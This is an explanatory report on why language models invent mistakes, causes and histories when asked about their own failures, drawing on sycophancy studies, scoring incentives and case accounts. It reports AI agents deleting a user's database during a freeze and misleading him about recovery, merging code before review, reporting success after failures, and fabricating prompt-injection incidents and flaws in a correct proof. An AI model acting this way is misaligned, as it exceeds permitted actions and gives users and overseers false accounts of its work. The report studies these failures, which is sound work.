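# Why language models invent mistakes when asked to describe their own failures

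## What counts as an invented error, and how it can be detected

People who use large language models to draft reports, write software or analyse data often ask them what went wrong in the work. The answer may be a "mistakes" section in a report, an apology in a chat, an incident report after a software failure or a correction notice. The term *error account* covers all of these here. Some error accounts are accurate. Others list mistakes that never happened, give false reasons for mistakes that did, or accept blame for something the model did not do. Researchers have written a great deal about the false statements that language models make about the world, usually under the name "hallucination", but much less about the false statements models make about their own work. People rarely check each entry in a "mistakes" section against independent evidence.

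### A constructed example

In a fictional case, a model drafts a report on a city's bus service. It reads spreadsheets, runs short programs to compute totals and writes the text. The user then complains, wrongly, that the draft counts weekend trips twice, and asks for a section on mistakes. Logs, saved versions of the draft and the source spreadsheets show four errors. The yearly total leaves out March, a ridership figure of 14,200 appears as 12,400, a chart labels thousands as hundreds, and the text gives the wrong year for a passenger survey.

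The "mistakes" section has five entries:

| Entry in the "mistakes" section | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The model swapped two digits when copying a ridership figure; this affected one table, and the draft now has the right number | The error and its cause are real, but two tables contain the wrong number and neither has changed |
| The total omits March because the source file was incomplete | The error is real, but the file was complete; a date filter in the model's own program removed March |
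| The model first used the mean fare instead of the median, then fixed it | No program computed a fare of any kind |
| The model misread the sample size of the passenger survey | Every saved version gives the correct sample size |
| The model counted weekend trips twice, as the user pointed out | The program counted each trip once |

Two measures from information retrieval describe how good such a list is. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 2/5. Recall is the share of real errors that the list reports, here 2/4. Both figures make the list look better than it is, because only one of the two matching entries gives the right cause. If a match must include the right cause, precision falls to 1/5 and recall to 1/4. If it must also be right about how far the error spread and whether anyone fixed it, both fall to zero.

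The example contains five kinds of failure. The mean fare and the misread sample size are *invented errors*, mistakes that the account reports but that never happened. The March entry has an *invented cause*, a false explanation of a real mistake. The entry on swapped digits misstates the extent and the remedy of a real error. In the weekend entry, the model accepts a false accusation. The account also omits two real errors, the chart label and the survey year. This five-way division is a working one introduced in this report, not based on any published taxonomy, and its categories can overlap. An accepted accusation lowers precision just as an invented error does, but the false content came from the user, so it arises under different conditions and requires different precautions.

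False claims about whether a mistake can be undone can do the most immediate damage. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". The deletion was real, but the agent also told him at first that a rollback would not work, and so appears to have misled him about whether he could recover the data. Checking only whether the agent had admitted the deletion would have missed this error.

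Precision and recall also have edge cases. If the work contains no errors, recall is undefined because its denominator is zero, and a single reported error makes precision zero. If an account lists no errors, precision is undefined. Vague entries cause more trouble in practice. "Some figures may be inaccurate" will match almost any real error, so a count means little unless each entry specifies where the error is and what is wrong.

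### How a model produces an account of its own work

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first set the model's internal values by *pretraining*, in which an algorithm runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the values so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities. The model produces a "mistakes" section the same way as any other text. After the words "The first mistake was", it computes what is likely to follow, given everything before it, and no separate step looks up what happened. If the earlier text includes a log of the work, the likely continuation may well be true.

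Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word pretraining creates a statistical pressure towards plausible falsehoods. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's explanatory page on the same work, notes that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a parenthesis open, and attributes the difference between these errors and hallucinations to the kinds of patterns in the data. Spelling patterns recur across many sentences, but a model can't learn a one-off fact, such as whether a particular spreadsheet lost its March rows, from general text.

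The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about tests. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never does worse on average. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, for example, guessing improves the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. Most widely used tests have no such penalty, so developers who tune models to do well on them end up with models that guess.

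After pretraining, developers usually have people compare answers, then train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. One known side effect is *sycophancy*, a tendency to say what the user seems to want or believe rather than what is accurate. Preferences about apologies may matter too. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 online workers three kinds of chatbot apology: rote, empathic and explanatory. The workers generally preferred the explanatory kind, although they favoured empathy after a biased answer and had no clear preference after a fabrication. The study did not examine training, but if the people who rate answers for training share this preference, their ratings would favour apologies that offer a cause, and raters without access to the logs cannot reward only the true causes.

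A model works from the text in its *context window*, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of earlier steps. The window has a fixed maximum size, so in a long job the early steps may drop out of it, or software may replace them with a summary. A model asked about a step that has left the window can rely only on whatever traces remain and on general patterns of what tends to go wrong in similar work.

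Models act on files and programs through *tool calls*. The model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out, and the result goes into the context window. That software can also log the request and the result. These logs, along with file versions and transcripts, form the *record*, meaning evidence of what happened that does not depend on the model's word. If the model writes in a transcript that it ran the tests and they passed, the transcript shows only that the model wrote this, so evidence of the test run has to come from the log.

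### Confabulation and lying

A person who lies says something they believe is false in order to mislead. Someone who *confabulates* need not disbelieve what they say or intend to mislead. The term comes from clinical work on memory disorders, and *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) cites a well-known description of it as "honest lying", in which the person takes a false memory to be true. In *provoked* confabulation, a question prompts the false account. The paper compares this to its own experiments, in which prompts referred models to a section that did not exist and the models tried to answer as if it did. It suggests that the models "may honestly believe" in the section, but this goes further than the evidence, since the outputs would look the same whether or not anything like belief produced them.

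Healthy people also confabulate when a question invites it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) built a dataset of people's responses to questions they could not answer. One response about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, falsely described a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and mandatory payouts at 65. Another described GROUP BY, a database command that aggregates rows, as a way to split a query into parallel parts. Both responses had the terms and structure of a good answer, but their facts were wrong. If invented errors follow the same pattern, tone and technical fluency will not reveal them. The fictional entry about mean and median fares, for example, reads like a mistake an analyst might make.

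According to *Confabulation* (2024), some writers prefer the word "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences, but much of the technical literature treats the two as synonyms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines confabulation much more narrowly, as a wrong output that persists when the prompt and the settings that control randomness in token selection are changed. It calls an error that occurs although the model has the relevant information a "semantic illusion". An invented mistake that vanished on a second run would not be a confabulation under that definition. This report uses the word in the broader sense of a fluent false account produced where knowledge or memory is missing, with no implication of intent. Applying the label still requires evidence that something was missing. If an account contradicts a full log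 that was in the context window, missing information cannot explain the error.

### Why admissions are easy to believe

An invented error is harder to detect than an invented success. If a model falsely reports that a program works, people tend to find out when they run it. An invented error produces nothing that could fail in this way. A reader who looks for the error and doesn't find it may conclude that the model has already fixed it, and many readers will not look, because an admission seems unlikely to be made up.

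There is good evidence for this last effect in people. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on false confessions and describes a reasonable, intuitive tendency to trust statements that go against the speaker's interest. Observers are far more likely to believe a suspect's admission than a denial, and they have little skill at telling true admissions from false ones. In one experiment in the review, prisoners gave true confessions to their own crimes on video and made up confessions to crimes they had not committed. Neither students nor police investigators could reliably tell the two apart, though the police were more confident. An admission can even outweigh what people have witnessed. In another experiment, participants were in the same room as an actor at the time of a supposed theft next door. When they heard that she had denied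 the theft, 95% continued to vouch for her, compared with 45% when they heard that she had admitted it.

These studies are of people judging people, and the reasoning behind the human tendency does not apply to a language model. A confession counts as evidence because the person making it can lose a job or their liberty. A model faces no such loss, and its training may well have favoured apologetic answers. *Beyond bullshit*, a philosophical paper on chatbot apologies, argues that they have the linguistic form of an apology only because chatbots echo what humans say, and that chatbots are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise. One can doubt the claim about agency and still accept that the form of an apology carries little information when it comes from a chatbot.

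Readers may trust a model more for admitting an error, even if the error is invented. Sen and Lee (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to talk with a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The chatbot itself, a second "expert" chatbot or a web page then corrected the claim. All three corrections changed beliefs about equally well, but participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, against 4.79 after the expert's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. The reported statistics imply that this trust comparison used only 102 of the 120 participants. Some participants said the self-correction made the chatbot seem more honest. The error was real and the correction true, so the experiment doesn't show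 whether admitting an invented error would earn the same trust. It also had no group that received no correction, so it can't show whether admitting an error earns more trust than leaving it uncorrected.

In the blog post *How AI Acknowledges Its Errors*, Maliszewski and Maliszewski (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot why they sometimes make up information instead of admitting that they don't know. All three replied with fluent explanations about predicting likely words, and two added that their training favours answering. Maliszewski and Maliszewski took the agreement as a sign that the problem is well understood. The explanations largely fit the published research, but the three models presumably learned from much the same public discussion of hallucination, so their agreement adds little independent support. None of the replies identified a particular wrong answer and traced its cause.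 They gave general explanations, which a model can repeat from its training text without any access to its own past work.

Kassin and colleagues cite an analysis of 125 criminal confessions, each proven false in at least one of four ways: no crime had taken place, the confessor could not physically have committed the crime, the police found the real perpetrator, or forensic tests established innocence. All four rely on evidence from outside the confession. The amount of detail in a confession proves little. For example, George Whitmore, whom New York detectives questioned for 26 hours in the 1960s, gave a detailed 61-page confession to murders that happened while he was in another state.

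Each kind of proof has a rough counterpart in the record of an AI system. The program may show that the supposed error did not occur, as with the weekend trips. The log may show that it could not have occurred, because nothing ever computed a fare. File versions may show that another person or program made the change, and a comparison with the source may show that the disputed figure was right. These checks depend on how much the record covers. A reported error that the record contradicts is invented, whereas one that has no match in a partial log is unsupported and may still be true. If the log in the bus example were partial, the 2/5 would be a lower bound on precision, and recall could be higher or lower. Some claims cannot be checked against any log. Fortune reported that one reason the Replit agent gave for its unauthorised commands was that it had panicked in response to empty queries.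 A log can confirm the commands and the empty queries, but not the panic.

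## Why a request for mistakes produces some even when there are none

The wording of a request can lead a model to report a mistake that isn't there. "Check this report" leaves open whether anything is wrong, but "Where is the mistake in this report?" takes for granted that there is one, which is called a *presupposition*. If the report is sound, the model can answer the question as asked only by inventing a mistake, because replying that there is none means disputing the user.

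### A test on an accepted proof

In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened* (2026), the set theorist Asaf Karagila describes trying this on his own work. He gave the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a link to a paper he had written with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut, which had already been accepted for publication, and asked where the mistake was in "the incorrect proof" of one of its theorems. The theorem is about measurable cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number. It assumes that the smallest measurable cardinal is also the smallest "inaccessible" one, and concludes that a smaller universe of sets inside the usual one contains a cardinal of a certain rank in the Mitchell order, which grades how strongly measurable a cardinal is. The proof reaches that rank by repeatedly applying a known result, the Mitchell covering lemma.

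ChatGPT first replied, vaguely, that the theorem would need a far stronger assumption and that the best known result was far weaker. The stronger assumption came from a different result in the same paper, and the weaker result came from an earlier paper by Karagila and Hayut. When Karagila asked for clarification, ChatGPT said the mistake was in a step about how a certain inner universe computes cardinals. The proof contains no such step, and the claim ChatGPT described is false. Karagila pointed out that the proof relies on the covering lemma instead. ChatGPT agreed, but then said the mistake was in the use of the covering lemma, because the paper did not supply a sequence of measures that the argument needed. Karagila cited definitions and theorems against this until he ran out of tokens, but ChatGPT did not back down.

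On another day he opened a temporary chat, so that the earlier conversation could not affect the answer, and asked ChatGPT to analyse the proof, this time without suggesting that it was wrong. ChatGPT replied that the proof seemed to hold up.

When Karagila objected to a particular claim, ChatGPT dropped it, but it never dropped the claim that the proof contained a mistake. This may be because he framed his objections as confusion about the replies and never withdrew his original description of the proof as incorrect, which stayed in the context window. A model that defers to what the user has stated could behave this way, although a single conversation isn't enough to establish that deference was the cause.

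Karagila also tried Google's Gemini 3. Its "thinking" mode mixed up the paper's authors and withdrew a claim about the literature when he asked for a reference, but it judged the proof probably correct. Its "Pro" mode reported a mistake in Lemma 3.2, which the paper does not contain. When he pointed this out, Gemini replied that a revision had removed the lemma. When he challenged that too, it placed the problem in the upper bound, which he had not asked about, and conceded that the result he had asked about seemed correct. The claim about a revision made the invented error harder to check, because a reader would have to compare versions of the paper instead of just looking for the lemma.

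This evidence is one user's account of a few conversations about one proof. A model's outputs also vary by chance, and Karagila does not report repeating either version of his question, so the wording may not explain the whole difference between the two ChatGPT sessions. The answer from Gemini's thinking mode suggests that a loaded question does not always produce an invented error. Estimating how often it does would require asking both versions of the question many times about many correct proofs.

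On her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane describes asking ChatGPT about advice it had never given. In a chat with no history, she told it that a month earlier it had urged her company to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The giraffe had since made no decisions and had stripped the campus trees of their leaves, and the board wanted an explanation and a formal apology. ChatGPT apologised and said it had put too much weight on charisma and physical presence, and too little on executive competence and "opposable thumbs".

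Because the first request could be read as a joke that ChatGPT reasonably played along with, Shane also tried a more ordinary complaint, that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season. It had given her no such advice, but it apologised again and said, plausibly, that it had used generic timing for planting after the last frost, which suits tomatoes and beans better. In the terms of the bus example, ChatGPT accepted a false accusation and invented a cause for it. This reply is more worrying than the first because nothing in it would strike a gardener as odd.

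### How a question acts as evidence

A presupposition carries information, and a listener who ignored it would often be making a mistake. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that one piece of work in ten contains an error. Suppose also that people ask "where is the mistake?" about 90% of the flawed pieces and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 pieces, 100 have an error and prompt 90 such questions, while the other 900 prompt 45. So 90 of the 135 questions concern work that really does contain an error:

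P(error | question) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67

The question alone raised the probability of an error from 0.1 to about 0.67. Similarly, in text written by people, a question about a mistake is presumably usually followed by a description of one, and a model that learns to predict such text would learn this pattern.

The size of the effect depends on who asks and why. If a team uses a template that requests a list of mistakes after every job, the question comes equally often with sound and flawed work, and the probability of an error should stay at 0.1. The effect also depends on how common errors are to begin with. If only one accepted proof in a hundred contained an error, the same question would raise the probability to only about 0.15. But the wording is the same in each case, and a model may have no other information.

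The question also doesn't indicate where the error is. Karagila summarises his proof in five steps. If an error exists with probability 0.67 and is equally likely to be in any of them, the probability for each step is about 0.13. A model that picks one step based only on the question will be wrong roughly 87% of the time, even though it is right to suspect an error. To do better, it has to find evidence in the proof.

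A fixed quota, such as "list five mistakes", presupposes both that errors exist and how many there are. If the work contains *k* distinct errors and the list must have *n* entries, with *n* larger than *k*, precision cannot exceed *k*/*n*. With two real errors and five entries, the best possible precision is 2/5, and with no real errors it is zero. A model can invent fewer errors by splitting one error into two entries or by listing matters of taste, but the reader may still take each entry for a separate error. Quotas can also cut recall. If the work contains ten errors, a list of exactly five distinct ones leaves out at least half. A person rating the reply quickly is likely to reward the full list, because counting five entries is easy, while checking whether they are true takes a record and some time.

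A prompt can ask for errors without requiring a set number of them. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to mark every distinct error in a solution to a coding problem, and to output exactly "No errors!" if the solution is completely correct. Because finding no errors counts as a complete answer, the wording no longer pressures the model to produce some, though the model may still have a tendency to find fault that it learned in training.

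### Measurements with other false premises

Controlled studies have measured how often models go along with other kinds of false premise. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple offers to app developers, which runs on the user's device. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. They sorted the replies by fixed rules, counting a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer or challenged the premise, and as a confident confabulation if it gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

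Apple's model confabulated on 69.1% of the questions (95% confidence interval 60.0% to 77.3%) and abstained on the rest. Three other small models confabulated less often on the same questions: Gemma-3-4B on 26.4%, Llama-3.2-3B on 12.7% and Ministral-3B on 7.3%. A general reluctance to refuse does not explain Apple's result, because its model refused 18.4% of a set of harmless requests to summarise text, while the other three refused none.

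The comparison is imperfect because Apple's model ran on a laptop and the others on hosted servers, and the audit did not record which build of Apple's model it tested. The confidence threshold may also make the other models look better than they are, since the audit would not count a false premise that a model accepted with a stated confidence of 70. Apple's model reported a confidence close to 99 almost regardless of whether it was right, so the threshold was unlikely to exclude its errors. Even so, the gaps are large, and they suggest that models of similar size can differ a great deal in how readily they accept a premise. The rates are weak evidence about much larger models.

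The audit also tested whether a reader could spot the confident errors. Pandey and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate right from wrong answers by 15 visible features, including length, hedging and stated confidence. The classifiers scored 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Repeated questioning worked far better, because invented answers tended to change from one run to the next. When the researchers asked each question five times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed, confident confabulation on 76 false-premise questions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. However, on ordinary factual questions the same method let through only about 28% of answers.

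Describing its mistakes requires a model to give an account of its past, and a related experiment shows how easily a request can lead a model to invent one. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, a study of supportive conversations, Chen (2026) gave a model messages in which a user described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind. The model invented a life story on about 40% of these turns. It claimed pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. No record is needed to tell that these claims are false, because a language model has no pets, childhood or breakups.

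Inviting the model to share something about itself mattered a great deal. In an earlier attempt, Chen used messages that pressed the model for support without inviting it to talk about itself, and it invented almost no biography. The model's instructions also mattered. The rate of invented biography was 0.22 under a plain assistant prompt, and when Chen added an instruction that the model had no personal past, the rate fell from 0.39 to 0.01. An unrelated rule of the same kind did not have this effect, so the content of the instruction made the difference.

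By analogy, telling a model that the work may contain no mistakes, or that it has no memory of an earlier session, might also reduce invented errors. Chen did not test this, and the analogy is imperfect. "You have no personal past" is true of every language model, so a developer can state it once for all conversations. But a developer can't say in advance whether a given report contains a mistake, which is what the user wants to find out.

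### What training rewards

Models sometimes invent an answer even when the prompt allows them to give none. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, opens with an example in which the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

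The preprint attributes part of this to the scoring described earlier, in which a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it examined marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still have scored a fair answer containing a hallucination above "I don't know".

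As a remedy, the preprint proposes that each test question state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With this penalty, the earlier condition for guessing becomes simple: an answer pays only when its probability of being right is greater than *t*. Take *t* = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 75% the expected score is exactly zero. At 60% it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and "I don't know" is the better reply, although the same guess would have earned 0.6 points under right-or-wrong marking. (The preprint prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure that the United Nations University uses in its summary.)

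None of this work tested models' accounts of their own errors, so extending it from "I don't know" to "I found no mistake" is an inference. Both replies disappoint someone who wanted an answer, but "I found no mistake" is a claim that can be right. Suppose a test gives a model one point for each correct verdict on a piece of work. The model estimates a probability *r* that the piece is sound and a probability *p* that its best candidate for an error is real. Reporting no mistake earns *r* points on average and naming the candidate earns *p*, so the model should report no mistake whenever *r* is greater than *p*. In the five-step proof above, *r* is about 0.33 and *p* about 0.13. Reporting no mistake therefore scores higher on average, even though an error is more likely than not, because the model has no idea which step is wrong.

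But if every piece of work in the test contains an error, *r* is zero, and naming an error never scores worse than reporting none. A model tuned on such a test would learn to always report an error. So whether training pushes models to invent errors depends on how much error-free work the training and test material contains, and on whether "nothing wrong" counts as a correct answer for that work.

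Training on people's ratings of answers may add to the pressure. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters favour complete, confident replies over admissions of uncertainty, and that training on their preferences teaches models to assert things they have no basis for. In one example, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answers 3:47 PM. The user objects that the model has no access to real-time data, and the model agrees and apologises. The apology was accurate, but it added nothing to the objection, so a similar apology could follow an objection that was wrong. DeVilling's argument is philosophical and rests on examples and earlier studies, not on an experiment that varied the training.

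### Where deference to the user comes from

Researchers have more often tested a related claim, that training on human preferences causes sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The stages were, in order, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, and training on preferences between pairs of responses.

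For one of their three tests, the researchers used SycEval, a method that challenges a model's answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. They took questions from mathematics and medicine, and recorded how often a model went from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
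| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate for two of the models and raised it slightly for the third. Across all three tests, it increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Scores on the other two tests, which measured agreement with a user's opinions and protection of the user's self-image, generally rose sharply between pretraining and the end of fine-tuning, then changed much less. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role and that developers' choice of earlier training data deserves more attention. This weakens the usual explanation of sycophancy but does not refute DeVilling, whose argument is about confident assertion in general.

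*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that a single score can mix together, deferring to claims in the prompt and retreating from an answer when the user objects. The study tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages. Every model that had only been through pretraining deferred to claims in the prompt. Retreating was largely absent at that stage but present in every model after further training. The distinction also fits requests for error accounts, since Karagila's phrase "the incorrect proof" is a claim in the prompt, while the bus user's complaint about weekend trips is an objection to something the model has already produced. If Yao and colleagues are right, changing only the later stages of training may not do much to reduce the effect of a loaded question.

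The two studies do not fully agree. In SycEval, models fresh from pretraining gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the behaviour being largely absent at that stage. SycEval's rebuttals may explain some of the gap, because they add justifications and citations to a simple objection. These additions are themselves claims in the prompt, so a model could yield to them through the kind of deference that Yao and colleagues found in every pretrained model.

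### Giving up a correct answer under challenge

How often a model abandons an answer depends heavily on what the user says. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the early FlipFlop experiment, in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of classifications across ten models and seven tasks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more recent, lower figures. The same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, while a false claim from the user changed 15% to 34%. Such claims led models to change right judgements to wrong ones at rates of 13% to 27.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 18% of trials. The tasks and models differed from those in FlipFlop, so the lower figures may not reflect progress.

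A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier SycEval study in which models showed sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of the changes were from wrong answers to right ones. For this reason, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back without new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. As the title indicates, suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at correcting wrong answers. A model that never gave way would invent fewer errors under pressure, but it would also fail to admit real ones.

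Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, provide the most detailed results for recent models. They tested eleven commercial models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. Models sometimes change an answer when nobody has objected, so Huang and Zhang measured the effect of the pushback by comparing each replay with a matching one that left it out.

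One set of questions asked whether the behaviour in a short story was morally acceptable. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of pushback added to the share of changed verdicts for four of the models:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer without giving another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
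| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

These results only partly support the idea that newer models resist pushback better. Claude Opus 5 did not shift under either kind of pushback, even on questions where its own answers were divided. Sonnet 5 was steadier than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, when the user merely disputed the answer, but far less steady when the user stated an opinion, a reversal that a single score would have hidden. Huang and Zhang do not treat the consensus labels on the moral questions as the truth, so they measured only whether a verdict changed, not whether it became less correct. Nine of the eleven models ran with visible reasoning off or minimal, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

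Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in under almost all conditions. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku dropped correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and when it showed no calculation in its reply, it switched 98% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 also changed many answers, but mostly from wrong to correct. It showed numerical work in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the politely worded objections, and when it did, it usually reached the correct answer. The same objections that led Sonnet to check its work led Haiku to simply agree. This suggests that a model's admission of error deserves little weight unless a fresh calculation supports it.

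Pushback had effects about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions where a model's own answers were already split than on those it answered consistently. Whether a passage contains a mistake is often similarly unclear, for example when a sentence is ambiguous or a choice of method is debatable. The results suggest that models would make more false admissions in such cases than over plain matters of fact, although Huang and Zhang measured changed verdicts, not admissions of fault.

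Some older evidence also suggests that larger models are less sycophantic. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared models within the same family and found up to 81.4% less sycophancy in larger models and up to 21.6% less in models trained for reasoning. Both figures are maximums, so typical reductions were smaller.

Telling a model that it is wrong appears to be a poor way to get it to find its real errors. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of objecting from the effect of the objection's content, using short factual questions and mostly older open models. A bare "I think that's wrong" unsettled correct answers but hardly ever repaired wrong ones. One test used 81 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B that had persisted after a request to answer again. Repeating the request repaired two of them, while neither a fresh chat nor an option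 to abstain repaired any. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct. Inviting a model to withdraw doubtful work could therefore remove a lot of sound work too.

When the user supplied a plausible wrong answer, the model also changed many correct answers to match it. A user who writes "the total leaves out March" may well get a real error fixed, but the model may just as readily accept an equally specific false claim, such as "you counted weekend trips twice."

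## Reports of events the model has no record of

A model can also invent an answer to a reasonable question. After a long piece of work, something may well have gone wrong, and a user might ask, "What went wrong in yesterday's session?" The model can answer accurately only if evidence of the session is still in its context window or in files it can open, and often only part of that evidence survives.

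### How a long session loses its history

Suppose the bus report from the constructed example took a full day. In the morning, the user asks whether the report should give the mean or the median fare. The model opens the fare spreadsheet and lists its column headings, and the user decides to leave fares out. For now, the context window contains the question, the tool call, the headings and the decision.

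Some events never enter the model's context window. The window receives only what the tools return, so if a program fails silently and prints nothing, no text shows whether it ran. Software may also cut the middle out of a long output before passing it to the model. The computation that led the model to choose one step over another leaves no text either, which is one reason its explanations of real errors can be false.

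By the afternoon the context window is nearly full, and the software has a model replace the oldest text with a summary, which developers of coding tools call *compaction*. A summary tends to keep decisions but lose the evidence for them. The morning's exchange might shrink to "mean vs median fare: resolved", which omits the column headings and the fact that nobody computed a fare. Summaries rarely list things that did not happen, so those are especially easy to lose.

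In the evening the user opens a new session, which starts from the summary. The model has the line about fares but can't tell whether it describes a question, a decision or a bug. The summary also doesn't mark which lines are based on a tool result and which are based only on what the model wrote earlier. If the user asks for a history of the mistakes, the model is likely to write that the first draft used the mean fare and a later one fixed it. This is one of the invented errors in the example, and the model can produce it without any false sentence in its context. The word "resolved" suggests there was a problem, and the model fills in the details from general patterns of what analysts get wrong.

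The model could instead have replied that the summary mentions fares but doesn't record what happened. If the software kept logs, the model could also have opened them.

Some tools let a model save notes to disk and read them in later sessions, but the notes preserve only what the model wrote down. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes building an app with Anthropic's model Claude, which had such a memory. When Claude merged a change without waiting for the tests, he asked whether it remembered what had happened the last time it did that. It did not, because it had saved no note of the incident. By his account, Claude did not make up a history, so a missing record does not always lead to an invention. In the same session, an automatic screenshot capture failed twice, and each time Claude moved on and reported success. Meiklejohn noticed the failures in the output, so lost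 context probably does not explain why Claude left them out.

### A security incident that never happened

The most detailed account of invented events in a working session comes from Jeff Huber's *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*. Huber was building an app with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote changes, and OpenAI's Codex, which reviewed them. The session was very long, and the software had compacted it repeatedly. Each turn also added a large operating manual and a list of 127 tasks to the context.

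Claude first made a real mistake, at 2:32 a.m. on 30 May 2026. It sent the command to merge a change in the same batch as the command to read Codex's verdict on it. The merge went through before the verdict appeared, and Codex had decided to block the change. Claude described this error correctly. Then, while writing up the follow-up fix, it reported a *prompt injection*, which is text planted in a file or web page to make a model follow an outsider's instructions.

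| Time | What Claude wrote | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 02:37 | A prompt injection had appeared while it read a file of build instructions; it had checked the file and executed nothing | None |
| 02:39 | It had invented the injection | A text search found no match |
| 02:51 | A prompt injection had appeared in a file of Codex's review output; how did Huber want to proceed? | None |
| 02:53 | It had invented this too | A search of both review files found no match |
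| 03:01 | A document it had just written described a command returning a run of integers from 404 to over 1000; it had invented this detail | The command had returned an empty list, twice |

Huber had just asked Claude whether it was OK, since it seemed to be making a lot of mistakes, when Claude reported an injection for the second time. This was fourteen minutes after its first report and twelve minutes after it had withdrawn that report. Claude now placed the supposed attack in a different file and gave an exact command. Huber took the report seriously and chose to investigate the injection before asking whether it was real.

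Claude's withdrawals are credible because text searches supported them, not because they are admissions. If the planted command had been in the review files, a search for it should have found it. But Claude also wrote that nothing like the injection existed "anywhere else this session", which a search of two files does not show. Claude's mention of a check isn't enough to make a withdrawal credible either, because Claude also claimed to have verified the file when it made the original false report.

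The last invention, a false detail about a command's output, would have been the hardest to trace. Huber had asked Claude for a document to hand the work over to a fresh session, and had told it to include no hallucinations. If Claude had not reread its draft, the next session would have started with the false detail among the true ones, with nothing to distinguish it from them.

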